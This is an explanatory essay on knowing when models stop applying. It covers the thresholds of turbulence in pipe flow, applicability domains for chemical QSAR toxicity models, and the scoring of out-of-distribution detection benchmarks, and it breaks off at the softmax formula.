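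Rayleigh, Kelvin and Heisenberg all worked on the problem, but this early work produced no critical Reynolds number for pipe flow. In 1923 Geoffrey Taylor applied the same method to fluid between two rotating cylinders, and his calculations agreed so well with his experiments that the method became a standard tool. Barkley warns that the resulting picture of turbulence is essentially irrelevant to pipes.

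In *Linearized pipe flow to Reynolds number 10^7*, Meseguer and Trefethen (2003) computed the modes of pipe flow up to Re = 10 million and found that every mode shrank. No real experiment could keep the flow laminar at that Reynolds number. In *Linear stability of pipe Poiseuille flow at high Reynolds number regime*, Chen, Wei and Zhang (2019) proved that the same holds at all Reynolds numbers above some threshold, but they did not give its value.

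A flow can amplify a disturbance for a while even if every mode shrinks. This is called transient growth, and in a pipe it starts with weak vortices whose axes lie along the flow. They lift slow fluid from the wall towards the centre and carry fast fluid the other way, which produces streaks of slow and fast flow. Two equations give a crude version, with v for the strength of the vortices, s for the strength of the streaks, and time t measured in pipe diameters travelled:

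- dv/dt = −v/Re
- ds/dt = v − s/Re

Both quantities eventually decay. If the vortices start at strength ε and there are no streaks at first, the solution is v = ε·e^(−t/Re) and s = ε·t·e^(−t/Re). The streaks grow until t = Re, when they reach about 0.37·ε·Re, and then fade. At Re = 2,000, they peak at about 740 times the initial strength of the vortices. The full equations also give streaks of order ε·Re.

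The squared term left out of the linear equations matters only when the disturbance is large enough. Vortices with a millionth of the flow speed produce streaks with less than a thousandth of it, so the squared term stays negligible and the disturbance dies out. Vortices a thousand times stronger would produce streaks nearly as fast as the flow itself, and the linear equations would no longer apply. Strong streaks can become unstable and break down into turbulence. Physicists call this a subcritical transition, meaning a change of state that a large enough disturbance can trigger even though all very small ones die out.

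### How large the disturbance has to be

If streaks break down once they reach some fixed strength, the crude model implies that the smallest disturbance able to trigger turbulence shrinks in proportion to 1/Re. Hof, Juel and Mullin (2003) tested this scaling in *Scaling of the turbulence transition threshold in a pipe*. A piston drew water at a fixed rate through a pipe 15.7 metres long and 2 centimetres wide. Undisturbed flow in this pipe stayed laminar up to Re = 24,000. Well downstream of the inlet, the team injected a short pulse of water through six half-millimetre holes, adding between 0.01% and 0.1% to the flow. Cameras further downstream recorded whether turbulence followed.

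The injection rate needed to trigger turbulence hardly changed as the main flow sped up, so relative to the main flow it fell as 1/Re for Reynolds numbers from 2,000 to 18,000. Near the threshold, the same pulse only sometimes caused turbulence, so the team repeated the experiment forty times for a single point on some of their curves. Pulses had to be stronger if they disturbed a length of flow shorter than about six pipe diameters.

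S. J. Chapman, a mathematician at Oxford, calculated a steeper fall, with the threshold proportional to Re to the power −3/2 at very high Re. Published exponents ranged from about −1/4 to −3/2. At a workshop in Delft in 1999, six of the researchers realised that they had been defining the size of a disturbance in different ways. For example, only some had divided the speed of the injected water by the speed of the flow. In *Threshold amplitudes for transition to turbulence in a pipe*, Trefethen, Chapman and colleagues (2000) converted the results to one definition, based on the root-mean-square speed of the disturbance throughout the pipe, and got −3/2 ± 0.3. They had to guess how far the injected water penetrated, and called the figure a rough working approximation. The later result of −1 refers to the amount of water injected, so it doesn't directly contradict theirs.

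The exponent matters for extrapolation. Between Re = 2,000 and Re = 100,000, the tolerable disturbance shrinks 50-fold if the exponent is −1 and about 350-fold if it is −3/2. Avila and his co-authors note that most experiments and simulations have stayed below Re = 10,000, which may be too low to show how the threshold behaves at very high Re.

The shape of the disturbance also affects the exponent, so definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. In experiments that Jorge Peixinho and Tom Mullin published in 2007, simple jets gave an exponent of −1. Pairs of neighbouring holes, one injecting water while the other removed it, gave −1.3 or −1.5 depending on the pair's orientation. Vishnu and Chola (2025), in *Finite Amplitude Scaling in Transitional Pipe Flows*, simulated random disturbances confined to a ring of fluid. The exponent was about −1.5 when the ring reached the wall and about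 −1.1 when it stopped 0.2% of the pipe's radius short of the wall. The disturbances that touched the wall also needed less energy to trigger turbulence. The contrast between these exponents is more reliable than their exact values, because the simulated pipe was only five diameters long and the researchers judged each case by its early growth instead of by many repeated runs.

A stronger disturbance is not always more likely to trigger turbulence. In *The critical point of the transition to turbulence in pipe flow*, Mukund and Hof (2017) injected water continuously through 20 holes at Re = 2,100. The jets severely distorted the flow near the holes, but it was laminar further downstream. A brief pulse through a single hole, if strong enough, produced turbulence every time. Turbulence at this Re draws its energy from the difference in speed between the centre of the pipe and the wall, which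 the continuous jets had reduced. Testing only the continuous jets would have wrongly suggested that the flow could withstand large disturbances.

Researchers use computers to search all possible shapes of disturbance for the weakest one that triggers turbulence, which they call the minimal seed. Any disturbance with less energy dies out, whatever its shape. In long pipes, the minimal seed is a compact patch about seven diameters long, quite unlike the vortices that grow most in the linear equations. The search takes a lot of computation, and nobody has yet run it at enough values of Re to determine the exponent for pipes.

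### A boundary that is not a line

On a chart of Re against the size of the disturbance, laminar and turbulent outcomes in pipe flow are interleaved rather than separated by a single curve. Tobias Schneider and colleagues showed this in simulations published in 2007, which covered part of the chart using a single shape of disturbance and values of Re between 3,840 and 3,900. The boundary is fractal, so magnifying it keeps revealing finer folds, where starting points that lead to long-lived turbulence lie next to others that soon return to laminar flow. Avila and his co-authors therefore draw the threshold as a band.

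Within the band, even if one disturbance leaves the flow laminar, a slightly different or even slightly weaker one may still trigger turbulence. Repeated trials can give only a probability of turbulence, as in the forty-run experiments, where tiny uncontrolled differences between pulses changed the outcome. A user who needs assurance that the flow will stay laminar has to stay below the band.

The boundary can also become more complicated as conditions change. In *Emergence of chaos and fractality in the basin boundary*, Wang, Ayats and colleagues (2026) simulated fluid between two cylinders rotating in opposite directions. As they raised the inner cylinder's Reynolds number, a simple boundary became fractal when it merged with a region of chaotic motion that had formed separately. They conclude that simple behaviour on the boundary at one setting does not guarantee it at nearby settings.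 They used a very small simulated volume to make the mechanism visible, so the Reynolds numbers at which the boundary became fractal don't apply to pipes.

### Puffs that decay or split

The threshold experiments measure what it takes to start turbulence. Reynolds also asked above what speed turbulence would last forever if water entered a very long pipe in a highly disturbed state, a question that doesn't depend on the apparatus.

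Just above the lowest Re at which turbulence appears, it takes the form of puffs, which are turbulent patches separated by laminar flow. The energetic part of a puff is about 5 to 10 pipe diameters long, and the puff drifts at roughly the average speed of the water. When puffs fill only part of a pipe, neither the laminar nor the turbulent friction law describes the pipe as a whole. Each puff eventually vanishes without warning, although puffs looked so stable in early experiments that researchers called them equilibrium puffs. The process is memoryless, meaning that an old puff is no more likely to vanish in the next second than a new one, so the chance that a puff survives for a time t is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average lifetime and depends on Re.

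Several groups tried to find the critical point by looking for the Re at which the puff lifetime τ becomes infinite. They proposed 1,750, 1,870 and 2,250. Experiments with longer pipes and larger samples then showed that τ rises extremely fast but stays finite, so individual puffs don't become permanent at any Re.

Turbulence can persist all the same because puffs also split. Now and then a puff sheds vortices that travel far enough ahead to seed a second puff. Splitting is memoryless too, and it becomes more frequent as Re rises. Kerstin Avila and co-workers measured both average times in 2011, and two curves fit the results:

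- time to decay = exp[exp(0.005556·Re − 8.499)]
- time to split = exp[exp(−0.003115·Re + 9.161)]

The unit is the time the water takes to travel one pipe diameter. The curves give these values:

| Re | Average time to decay | Average time to split |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 840,000 | 140 million |
| 2,040 | 25 million | 15 million |
| 2,100 | 21 billion | 920,000 |

At a Reynolds number of 2,000, nearly every turbulent puff decays before it splits, while at 2,100 nearly every puff splits first. The published estimate of the point where the mean times to decay and to split are equal is 2,040 ± 10. Both times there are about 20 million times as long as the flow takes to travel one pipe diameter. In a 2-centimetre pipe carrying water at 0.1 metres per second, a typical puff would travel 400 kilometres over a month and a half before decaying or splitting. Earlier experimenters had watched puffs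 for a few hundred or a few thousand diameters, which helps explain why their estimates of the critical point ranged from 1,800 to 2,400.

The crossing point leaves out interactions between puffs. Mukund and Hof included them by making a glass tube 2 millimetres wide and 16 metres long behave like an endless pipe. Whenever a sensor near the exit detected a puff, a jet near the inlet created a new one, so the pattern of puffs leaving the pipe re-entered it with the same spacing. This method requires each new puff to be equivalent to the one it replaces, and they checked that puffs made in two different ways became statistically identical within about 200 diameters. At Re = 2,020 all the turbulence eventually died out, although the last puff passed through the pipe about 4,000 times. At Re = 2,060 turbulence settled to fill about 14% of the pipe's length, whether it had started at 4%, 10% or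 17%. The critical point therefore lies between these two Reynolds numbers, which agrees with the estimate from single puffs.

Combining these results with the stability calculations gives a regime map with two axes:

| Re | Very small disturbance | Large disturbance of a suitable shape |
|---|---|---|
| Below 81 | Shrinks from the start | Shrinks from the start |
| 81 to about 1,500 | Dies out, perhaps after growing | Dies out |
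| About 1,500 to 2,040 | Dies out | Creates puffs, all of which decay in the end |
| 2,040 to about 2,300 | Dies out | Creates puffs that split often enough to persist |
| Above about 2,300 | Dies out, at least up to 10 million | Creates turbulence that spreads along the pipe |

Someone who tested only very small disturbances would see laminar flow return in every row. Even millions of such tests would not show that turbulence is possible, let alone where it becomes possible.

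How a puff splits is clear only at values of Re where splitting is common. Svirsky, Grafke and Frishman (2025), in *Self-Replication of Turbulent Puffs*, examined eight spontaneous splits in simulations at Re = 2,200. In each, the puff lengthened before a laminar gap opened inside it. The same analysis at lower Re, where splits are too rare to simulate, found a different intermediate state between one puff and two. *An Optimal Seed Reveals the Dynamical Route to Spontaneous Splitting* (2026) identifies the small change within a puff that most efficiently starts a split at Re = 2,230. The mechanism could differ near Re = 2,040, where splitting becomes more likely than decay.

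### Scaling up from pairs of puffs

Physicists suspected that the onset of lasting turbulence follows a pattern called directed percolation. In a simple model of this pattern, each cell in a row is either active or empty. At every time step, each active cell activates each of two nearby cells with probability p, then becomes empty. Only active cells can activate others, so an empty row stays empty. At p = 0.5, each active cell activates one other on average, but the activity still dies out because two active neighbours often activate the same cell. The activity lasts only if p is above about 0.64. Just above this critical value, the fraction of active cells grows as the difference between p and the critical value, raised to the power 0.276.

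In theory, many different systems share this exponent if they meet four conditions. The active fraction must fall continuously to zero at the critical point, the system must have a single inactive state from which activity can't restart by itself, its parts must not influence one another over long distances, and the medium must have no fixed irregularities. Laminar flow can serve as the inactive state because it is linearly stable. *Beyond chaos* (2025), a review of turbulence theory, describes how Shih and colleagues derived the prediction for pipes from interacting modes of motion in the Navier–Stokes equations.

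No one can test the prediction directly in a straight pipe. In *Directed percolation and puff jamming near the transition to pipe turbulence*, Lemoult, Mukund and colleagues (2024) estimate that one data point well inside the relevant range would take about 100 years and a pipe 4,000 metres long. So they measured how puffs interact at close quarters, using trains of up to 1,000 puffs and pressure sensors along the pipe. They found four effects:

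- A puff pushes the next one downstream. At a separation of l diameters, it adds 0.22·e^(−l/12) times the average flow speed, which is about 3% at 25 diameters and practically nothing at 100.
- It also shortens the life of the downstream puff, by more than a hundredfold at close range when Re = 2,015.
- A puff just downstream delays the splitting of the one behind it.
- Each puff drifts randomly around its average speed.

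The team simulated a pipe 100 million diameters long, treating each puff as a point that follows these rules. Turbulence became permanent at Re = 2,040.22, and just above that value the density of puffs scaled with the directed percolation exponent of 0.276. The lengths and durations of the laminar gaps also matched directed percolation. A separate calculation indicated that the pushing and other effects stop mattering very close to the critical point.

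The scaling regime extends only 0.05% above the critical point, or about one unit of Re. The team could not reliably measure the density of puffs closer than two units from the critical point. At that distance the puffs crowd together in regular queues, and the measured densities agree well with the model. The experiments therefore support the model just outside the scaling regime it was built to study, and the exponent within that regime comes from theory and simulation.

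There are still good reasons to trust the extrapolation. The measured interactions change gradually with Re, with no jump at the critical point, and a simplified model gave the same kind of transition when the team varied the decay and splitting rates tenfold. But the approach doesn't quite meet Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues' condition that each empirical part of a model stay within its tested range. The team measured the effect of spacing on decay only up to Re = 2,015 and on splitting only from Re = 2,084, so at 2,040 the model relies on fitted curves for both.

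More direct evidence has since come from bent pipes. In *Directed percolation transition to turbulence in pipe flow*, a conference abstract, Zhuang, Mukund and Hof (2025) report that a slight bend greatly shortens the time the flow needs to settle. This let them measure the critical exponents, and they found that directed percolation describes the whole transition from laminar to fully turbulent flow. The result strongly supports the theory for pressure-driven flows. But they attribute the wide range over which the theory applies to a fundamental change in how patches of turbulence interact, so the bend does more than shorten the settling time.

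### Which steps needed the equations

Theorists used the Navier–Stokes equations to show that infinitesimal disturbances don't cause turbulence, and to search by computer for the most dangerous disturbance. Simulations based on the equations gave the same puff lifetimes as experiments. None of this is possible for a system without known equations, such as an AI system. Researchers may see every small disturbance die out but be unable to tell whether a larger one would too, and they can't calculate which shapes of disturbance to try.

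The laboratory methods transfer better to other systems. Measuring a threshold requires only disturbances of controlled size and many repetitions, although researchers must first define "size", and pipe researchers disagreed about that even for jets of water. Scaling up from local interactions requires parts that are statistically alike, behave independently of their history and affect only their near neighbours, but it doesn't require equations for the inside of a puff. Experiments established all three conditions for puffs, and each would need its own test in another system.

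The critical value doesn't hold even for pipes of other shapes. *Experimental investigation of transitional flow in a toroidal pipe* (2015) describes a ring-shaped pipe in which friction rises without a jump and chaotic motion begins near Re = 4,400. *Laminar and Turbulent Flow in Wavy Pipes under Strong Wall Modulations* (2025) reports that the onset in pipes with wavy walls depends on the height of the waves. An engineer can solve the same equations for a new pipe shape, but without equations would have to measure the boundary between regimes again.

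## Chemical models and the distance from training data

Chemists predict how toxic a new molecule will be to fish by fitting statistical models to compounds that laboratories have already tested. They can't calculate toxicity from the laws of physics, because the molecule has to cross membranes, survive the animal's metabolism and act on proteins that biologists may not have identified, and no governing equation covers all of these steps. To judge whether a model holds for a new compound, they mostly look at how far the compound is from the tested ones.

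### From molecular structure to predicted toxicity

A quantitative structure–activity relationship, or QSAR, is a model that predicts a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity, from numbers that describe its molecules. These numbers are called descriptors. Terry Schultz and co-workers, for example, fitted this equation to 384 aromatic compounds tested on *Tetrahymena pyriformis*, a single-celled pond organism:

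log(1/C) = 0.54 · logP + 16.2 · Amax − 5.9

C is the concentration, in millimoles per litre, that halves the organism's growth. LogP measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more soluble the compound is in oil than in water, and Amax measures how readily it accepts electrons. For a compound with a logP of 2 and an Amax of 0.32, the equation gives log(1/C) = 0.36, so C is about 0.43. Each additional unit of logP multiplies the predicted toxicity by about 3.5.

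The descriptors make chemical sense, since oily compounds enter cell membranes easily and compounds that readily accept electrons tend to react with proteins. But the coefficients come entirely from the 384 compounds. The equation also gives a toxicity for a compound with a logP of 12, even though such a compound would hardly dissolve in the pond. The equation has no equivalent of the Knudsen number, which can be used to tell when the fluid equations are about to fail.

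### What regulators ask for

In 2004 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, agreed five principles for QSAR models used in regulation:

1. The model predicts a clearly defined property, known as the endpoint.
2. Its algorithm is unambiguous, so that other people can reproduce its predictions.
3. It has a defined domain of applicability.
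4. Its developers report how well it fits its own data and how well it predicts other data.
5. It has a mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

Regulators then found in practice that a valid model can still produce unacceptable predictions. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore added four principles for individual predictions: the inputs should be correct, the substance should be within the model's domain, the prediction should be reliable, and the outcome should suit the regulatory purpose. The current second edition (2024) also provides a standard format for reporting results that combine several predictions.

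An assessor works through a checklist and rates the uncertainty of each item as low, medium or high. If the substance is clearly outside the domain, the assessor should normally disregard the prediction, with exceptions such as when nobody can carry out the experiment and the regulator still needs a number. In borderline cases, the decision depends on other evidence, especially the model's record on similar substances. New measurements can justify using a prediction for a substance formally outside the domain if they show that the model works well for closely related substances.

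The OECD doesn't prescribe a method for drawing the boundary, and not all developers draw one. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models to Predict Thyroid Hormone System Disruption* (2025) found no explicit domain for 32 models, about 37% of those it covered. The framework was less of a change for the EU's chemicals agency, ECHA, which described it in 2024 as a record of what the agency had learned from ten years of evaluating QSAR results.

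### Ranges and hulls

The simplest domain is a box. A compound is inside if every descriptor x_j satisfies

min_j ≤ x_j ≤ max_j

where the limits are the lowest and highest values among the training compounds. The box misses combination novelty, and it includes any empty space between clusters of training compounds. Sushko (2012), in *Applicability domain of QSAR models*, criticises it as too broad for these reasons. Rotating the axes to follow the main directions in which the training data vary gives a tighter box when descriptors rise and fall together, but the empty spaces remain.

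The convex hull cuts off the unoccupied corners. A compound is inside the hull if its descriptors are a weighted average of those of the n training compounds:

x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with every weight at least 0 and the weights adding up to 1

The hull still takes in holes, and in a space with many descriptors a large share of quite ordinary compounds fall just outside it.

### A leverage calculation with one descriptor

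Leverage comes from linear regression, where it measures how far a compound lies from the centre of the training data, allowing for their spread. Put the training data in a matrix X, with one row per compound, one column per descriptor and a column of ones for the constant term. The leverage of a new compound with row x is then

h = x (XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵀ

With a single descriptor this becomes

h = 1/n + (x − mean)² / S

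where S is the sum of the squared deviations of the training compounds from their mean. The average leverage of the training compounds is always (p + 1)/n, where p is the number of descriptors, and by convention chemists set the warning limit at three times this average.

Take 20 training compounds with a mean of 2 and S = 20. The warning limit is 3 × (1 + 1)/20 = 0.3.

- A compound at 4 has h = 0.05 + 4/20 = 0.25, so it is inside.
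- A compound at 5 has h = 0.05 + 9/20 = 0.50, so it is outside.

The boundary falls at about 4.24 on the upper side and −0.24 on the lower.

If the straight-line relation holds and measurements scatter around it with standard deviation σ, the typical prediction error for a compound with leverage h is σ√(1 + h). This is 1.12σ for the compound at 4 and 1.22σ for the one at 5, an increase of only about 10%. The main danger beyond the limit is that the relation may stop being a straight line, which leverage does not measure.

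Leverage also doesn't detect gaps in the training data. Suppose ten of the training compounds have a descriptor value of 1 and the other ten have a value of 3. The mean is 2 and S is 20, as above. A new compound at 2 has the lowest possible leverage, 0.05, although no training compound is near it. The compound at 4 is also inside the domain, although its value is higher than any in the training data.

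### Mahalanobis distance

The same idea works for models that are not regressions. The Mahalanobis distance D of a compound from the training mean m is given by

D² = (x − m) C⁻¹ (x − m)ᵀ

where C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each descriptor varies and how the descriptors vary together. Leverage is a rescaled version of it, h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1).

Mahalanobis distance, D, is more useful than ordinary distance when descriptors are correlated. Suppose molecular weight and number of atoms, each measured in standard deviations from its mean, have a correlation of 0.9. A compound that is 2 above the mean on both is simply a large molecule, and its D is about 2.1. A compound that is 2 above on weight and 2 below on number of atoms is equally far from the mean by ordinary distance, but it is unusual because it has a few very heavy atoms, and its D is about 8.9. The method can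 therefore detect some new combinations of descriptor values, but because it treats the training data as one oval cloud, it has the same problem with clusters as leverage.

### Nearest neighbours and the Tanimoto coefficient

Instead of measuring from the centre, chemists can measure from the closest training compounds. They often describe each molecule by a fingerprint, a string of bits in which each bit records whether some small pattern of atoms is present. If one molecule has a bits switched on, another has b, and they share c of them, their Tanimoto coefficient is

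T = c / (a + b − c)

If one fingerprint has 40 bits set, another has 50, and they share 30, then T = 30/(40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5. Identical fingerprints give T = 1, and 1 − T serves as a distance.

A limit is still needed. One rule, used in a study discussed below, takes the average distance d from the new compound to its three nearest training compounds. It then compares d with the same average for the training compounds themselves:

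z = (d − mean of the training averages) / (standard deviation of the training averages)

The compound is outside the model's domain if z exceeds about 1.64, which only 5% of cases should exceed if the averages are normally distributed. If the training averages have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the limit is about 0.56.

Neighbour distances can handle clusters and holes in the training data, but they depend on a measure of similarity that may have little to do with the property being predicted. The Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, objects in its *DS10* guidance that thresholds are arbitrary and that only a few of a molecule's features carry predictive information, whereas the distance counts all of them. The OECD makes a related point about cross-linking agents, whose effect depends on having several particular fragments at once. A molecule with only one of those fragments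 may look very similar but behave quite differently.

### Density estimates

Density methods place a small hill over each training compound and add up the hills:

f(x) = Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2s²)

Here ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance to training compound i, and s sets the width of the hills. A compound is outside the domain if its f(x) is lower than that of, say, 95% of the training compounds.

The density estimate f can reveal the hole in the leverage example, but only with a suitable width s. If s = 0.3, f is about 10 at each cluster and 0.08 midway between them, so the midpoint is clearly outside the domain. If s = 1, f is 11.4 at each cluster and 12.1 at the midpoint, so the midpoint looks like the best-supported place. With many descriptors, there are seldom enough compounds to estimate the density well at any width.

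### Whether distance tracks error

All these measures rest on the assumption that similar molecules behave alike. Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues (2004), in *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator*, tested it on 20 sets of in-house activity data. They repeatedly withheld some molecules, built a model from the rest and compared its predictions with the known activities. Predictions were most accurate for molecules with a very similar neighbour in the training set, or with many fairly similar ones. This held whichever modelling method or descriptors they used, even when they measured similarity with different descriptors from the model's own. The trend was weaker for many of the diverse training sets. It seemed to be stronger in data where similar structures tended to have similar activities, as one would expect if the measures depend on that assumption.

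That study supports using distance to rank predictions, but a regulator also needs a cut-off. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, compared several definitions on two neural networks that predict how strongly chemicals build up in living organisms. Each network used five descriptors and 378 training compounds. One test set consisted of 95 compounds chosen at random from the same source as the training data. Another 108 came from a different software package and were less like the training compounds. The results for one of the networks were as follows, where Q² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the training average:

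| Definition of the domain | Excluded from random test set (of 95) | Excluded from second test set (of 108) | Q² for the rest of the second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.616 |
| Descriptor ranges | 0 | 2 | 0.678 |
| Convex hull | 22 | 31 | 0.721 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the centre | 6 | 5 | 0.624 |
| Distance to five nearest neighbours | 8 | 13 | 0.745 |
| Density | 29 | 46 | 0.766 |

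The density method gave the best accuracy but rejected 43% of the second test set. Neighbour distance was almost as accurate on this network and rejected only 12%. The hull rejected nearly a quarter of the random test set, though those compounds came from the same source as the training data. The network predicted these rejected compounds slightly better than the ones the hull kept. The same was true of the six compounds that Mahalanobis distance rejected.

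The ranking of methods is unreliable. Three compounds with badly underestimated values strongly influenced the results, which is why the box raised Q² so much by excluding two compounds. On the second network, neighbour distance raised Q² only from 0.633 to 0.656, while density raised it to 0.813. Sahigara and colleagues concluded that no definition suits every case and advised trying all of them.

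The choice of limit mattered at least as much as the choice of distance. With ordinary distance from the centre, five common rules for setting the limit excluded anywhere from 1 to 36 of the 108 compounds. One of those rules sets the limit at the distance of the farthest training compound, so a single outlying compound can make the domain very large. This rule excluded none of the random test set and four compounds from the second. *SbD4Skin by EosCloud* (2025), a set of models for skin toxicity, still applies it to some of its descriptors.

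### When the error bars themselves go wrong

Many QSAR models now attach an uncertainty estimate to each prediction. The leading methods assume that new compounds come from the same distribution as the training compounds, so they may not give an unusual compound the wide error bar it needs. If they always did, a separate applicability domain might be unnecessary. *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations Can Help Determine When Uncertainty Estimates Are Less Reliable* (Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson, 2026) tests whether distance from the training data can show where the error bars fail.

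They used 45 public datasets and two from the agrochemical company Syngenta. On each dataset, they trained models made of many decision trees and applied the three-neighbour Tanimoto rule. The most important test compounds were either newer than the training compounds or from different structural clusters. For numerical properties, they used conformal prediction, which here produces intervals meant to contain the true value 68% of the time. For yes-or-no properties, they used Venn-ABERS, which turns a model's score into a probability.

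In 75% of comparisons on the 21 public datasets with numerical properties, the intervals contained the true value less often outside the domain than inside it. Average coverage inside the domain never reached the 68% target, though it sometimes came very close. The result was clearer for Syngenta's logP measurements, where the researchers retrained the model at four dates and tested it each time on the compounds measured next. The intervals met the target inside the domain at two of the dates and nearly met it at a third, but they never met it outside.

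The evidence is weaker for yes-or-no properties. Across 12 datasets from the public database ChEMBL, the predicted probabilities were worse outside the domain in 25% to 92% of the datasets, depending on the test set and the measure of quality. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was statistically significant in at most half of the datasets. In another 12 datasets, from the US toxicity-testing programme Tox21, most differences were in the expected direction but none was significant. Each of these test sets had only 4 to 20 compounds outside the domain, too few to show much.

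Hosni and colleagues conclude that an explicit domain is not redundant, and most of their results point that way, but the size of the benefit is much less certain. In the ChEMBL classification data and the logP data, predictions worsened outside the domain more consistently than uncertainty estimates did, so the error bars already reflected part of the loss in accuracy.

Their rule would also be awkward to use. It placed 57% to 96% of the newer ChEMBL compounds outside the domain but only 2% to 4% of the newer Tox21 compounds, partly because the limit depends on the spacing of the training compounds. In a diverse training set the compounds are far apart, so the rule accepts new compounds that are far from any tested compound.

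### Activity cliffs

Sometimes two nearly identical molecules have very different effects. Chemists call such a pair an activity cliff. A small extra group of atoms may, for instance, stop a drug from fitting into the pocket of the protein it is meant to block. Rajarshi Guha and John Van Drie proposed an index in 2008 that measures how steep a cliff is:

steepness = |difference in activity| / (1 − T)

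If two molecules differ a hundredfold in potency, their activities differ by 2 on a logarithmic scale. The steepness is 4 when T = 0.5 and 40 when T = 0.95.

In the extreme case, the model's inputs are identical for both molecules. The antidepressant citalopram is a mixture of two mirror-image molecules. According to the US label for escitalopram, which contains only one of them, that molecule is at least 100 times as potent as the other at blocking serotonin reuptake. Many fingerprints do not record handedness, so they are identical for both molecules. A model that uses only such a fingerprint must predict the same potency for both, so it will be wrong by a factor of at least 10 for one of them. Leaving pipe roughness off the list of variables causes the same kind of error. Adding a descriptor for handedness would separate the two molecules, but the model would still need enough examples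 to learn how handedness affects potency.

A compound on a cliff passes every distance test, since it has a close neighbour in the training data. More cautious thresholds don't help, because the failure is in the middle of the domain. Cliffs may also matter more in practice than novelty does. Robert Sheridan, who led the 2004 study of similarity, later examined how the accuracy of a company's models changed as it updated them, and put his conclusion in the title: *Prediction Accuracy of Production ADMET Models as a Function of Version: Activity Cliffs Rule* (2022). (ADMET models predict how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug, and how toxic it is.)

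### Inputs, expected error or stages

Chemists still disagree about what the domain should describe. The OECD's 2007 guidance defined it as the region of chemical structures and responses in which a model makes predictions "with a given reliability". That wording combines a region of inputs with a level of error, but the inputs in that region aren't always the ones the model predicts reliably.

Some researchers define the domain by the inputs. A user can then check whether a compound is in the domain before making any prediction, without knowing the outcome for any similar compound, and others can verify the check. But this approach excludes some compounds unnecessarily. Sahigara and colleagues found a compound for which the network made a good prediction but that fell outside the domain under five of the definitions they tried.

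Others define the applicability domain by expected error, because users care about error. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) describes the domain as the range of data for which predictions should be reliable and accurate. On this view, any quantity that separates good predictions from bad ones can mark the boundary, including disagreement among several models. But modelers must estimate the expected error, usually from compounds that resemble the training set. The estimate is itself a model with its own domain, and it can fail outside that domain, as the error bars did in Hosni and colleagues' study.

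Hanser, Barber and colleagues (2018), in *Applicability domain and confidence in predictions*, argue that the dispute comes from using one term for several things. Thierry Hanser works at Lhasa Limited, a British charity that makes software for predicting toxicity. He and his co-workers split the domain into three stages:

| Stage | Question | Typical evidence | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
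| Applicability | Can I use this model for this compound? | Chemical class, descriptor ranges, fragments absent from the training set | The model's designer |
| Reliability | Is the prediction reliable enough for my purpose? | Closeness of neighbours, quality of their data, the model's past errors on them | The user |
| Decidability | Does the prediction support a clear decision? | Agreement among neighbours or among parts of the model, strength of the final probability | The user |

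A compound that fails at any stage goes no further. Letting the user set the later limits makes sense because the same model can serve different purposes. An accuracy of 83% may be fine for screening a million candidate drugs, where a single mistake matters little, but not for judging whether one chemical is safe.

The OECD's framework has a similar structure and also uses the term "decidability". In its example, a model predicts with high uncertainty that a substance's solubility in water is 0.09 milligrams per litre, and the regulatory threshold is 0.10. Even if the substance is well inside the model's domain, the prediction is too uncertain to show which side of the threshold the solubility is on.

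Hanser and colleagues call the three stages independent. They address separate questions, but the last two rely partly on the same evidence, the compound's nearest neighbours. If those neighbours include both sides of a known activity cliff, their measured values conflict, and the last stage shows that the prediction is undecided. If only one side of the cliff has been tested, their values agree, and the compound passes all three stages with a confident prediction that is wrong.

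## Benchmark tests of out-of-distribution detection

A neural network that sorts photographs of animals will also give an answer for a photograph of a house number. Machine-learning researchers build automatic checks for such inputs, much as chemists check whether a compound lies within a model's domain. This task is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a term that *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). The 2016 paper also made the task easy to test by treating one existing dataset as familiar and another as foreign. An OOD benchmark usually measures only whether a detector can tell which dataset an input came from, whereas the chemists' tests measured whether predictions got worse far from the training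 data.

### Scoring a detector

A typical test has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.
2. Choose a formula that gives every input a score, with higher scores for inputs that seem more familiar.
3. Compute the score for CIFAR-10 photographs held back from training, and for images from a foreign dataset, such as the house numbers in SVHN.
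4. Measure how well the scores separate the two groups.

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen foreign one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three familiar images score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70 and two foreign ones score 0.80 and 0.60. The familiar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

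In use, a detector also needs a threshold. Researchers often set it so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and report the share of foreign inputs that also pass. This share is the false-positive rate at 95%, where a "positive" is an input the detector accepts as familiar.

Neither measure depends on how common foreign inputs are, but the share of alarms that are correct does. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive, 1% of them foreign, and a detector catches 95% of foreign inputs with a false-positive rate of 5%. It catches 95 of the 100 foreign inputs but also raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 familiar ones, so only 16% of its alarms are correct. If half the inputs were foreign, 95% of its alarms would be correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other, and they reported a second measure that takes the proportions into account. But that measure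 depends on the proportions chosen for the benchmark. In one of their tests with CIFAR-10, two thirds of the inputs were foreign.

### Confidence and feature distance

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the classifier's own confidence as the score. A classifier produces a number z for each of its K classes, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

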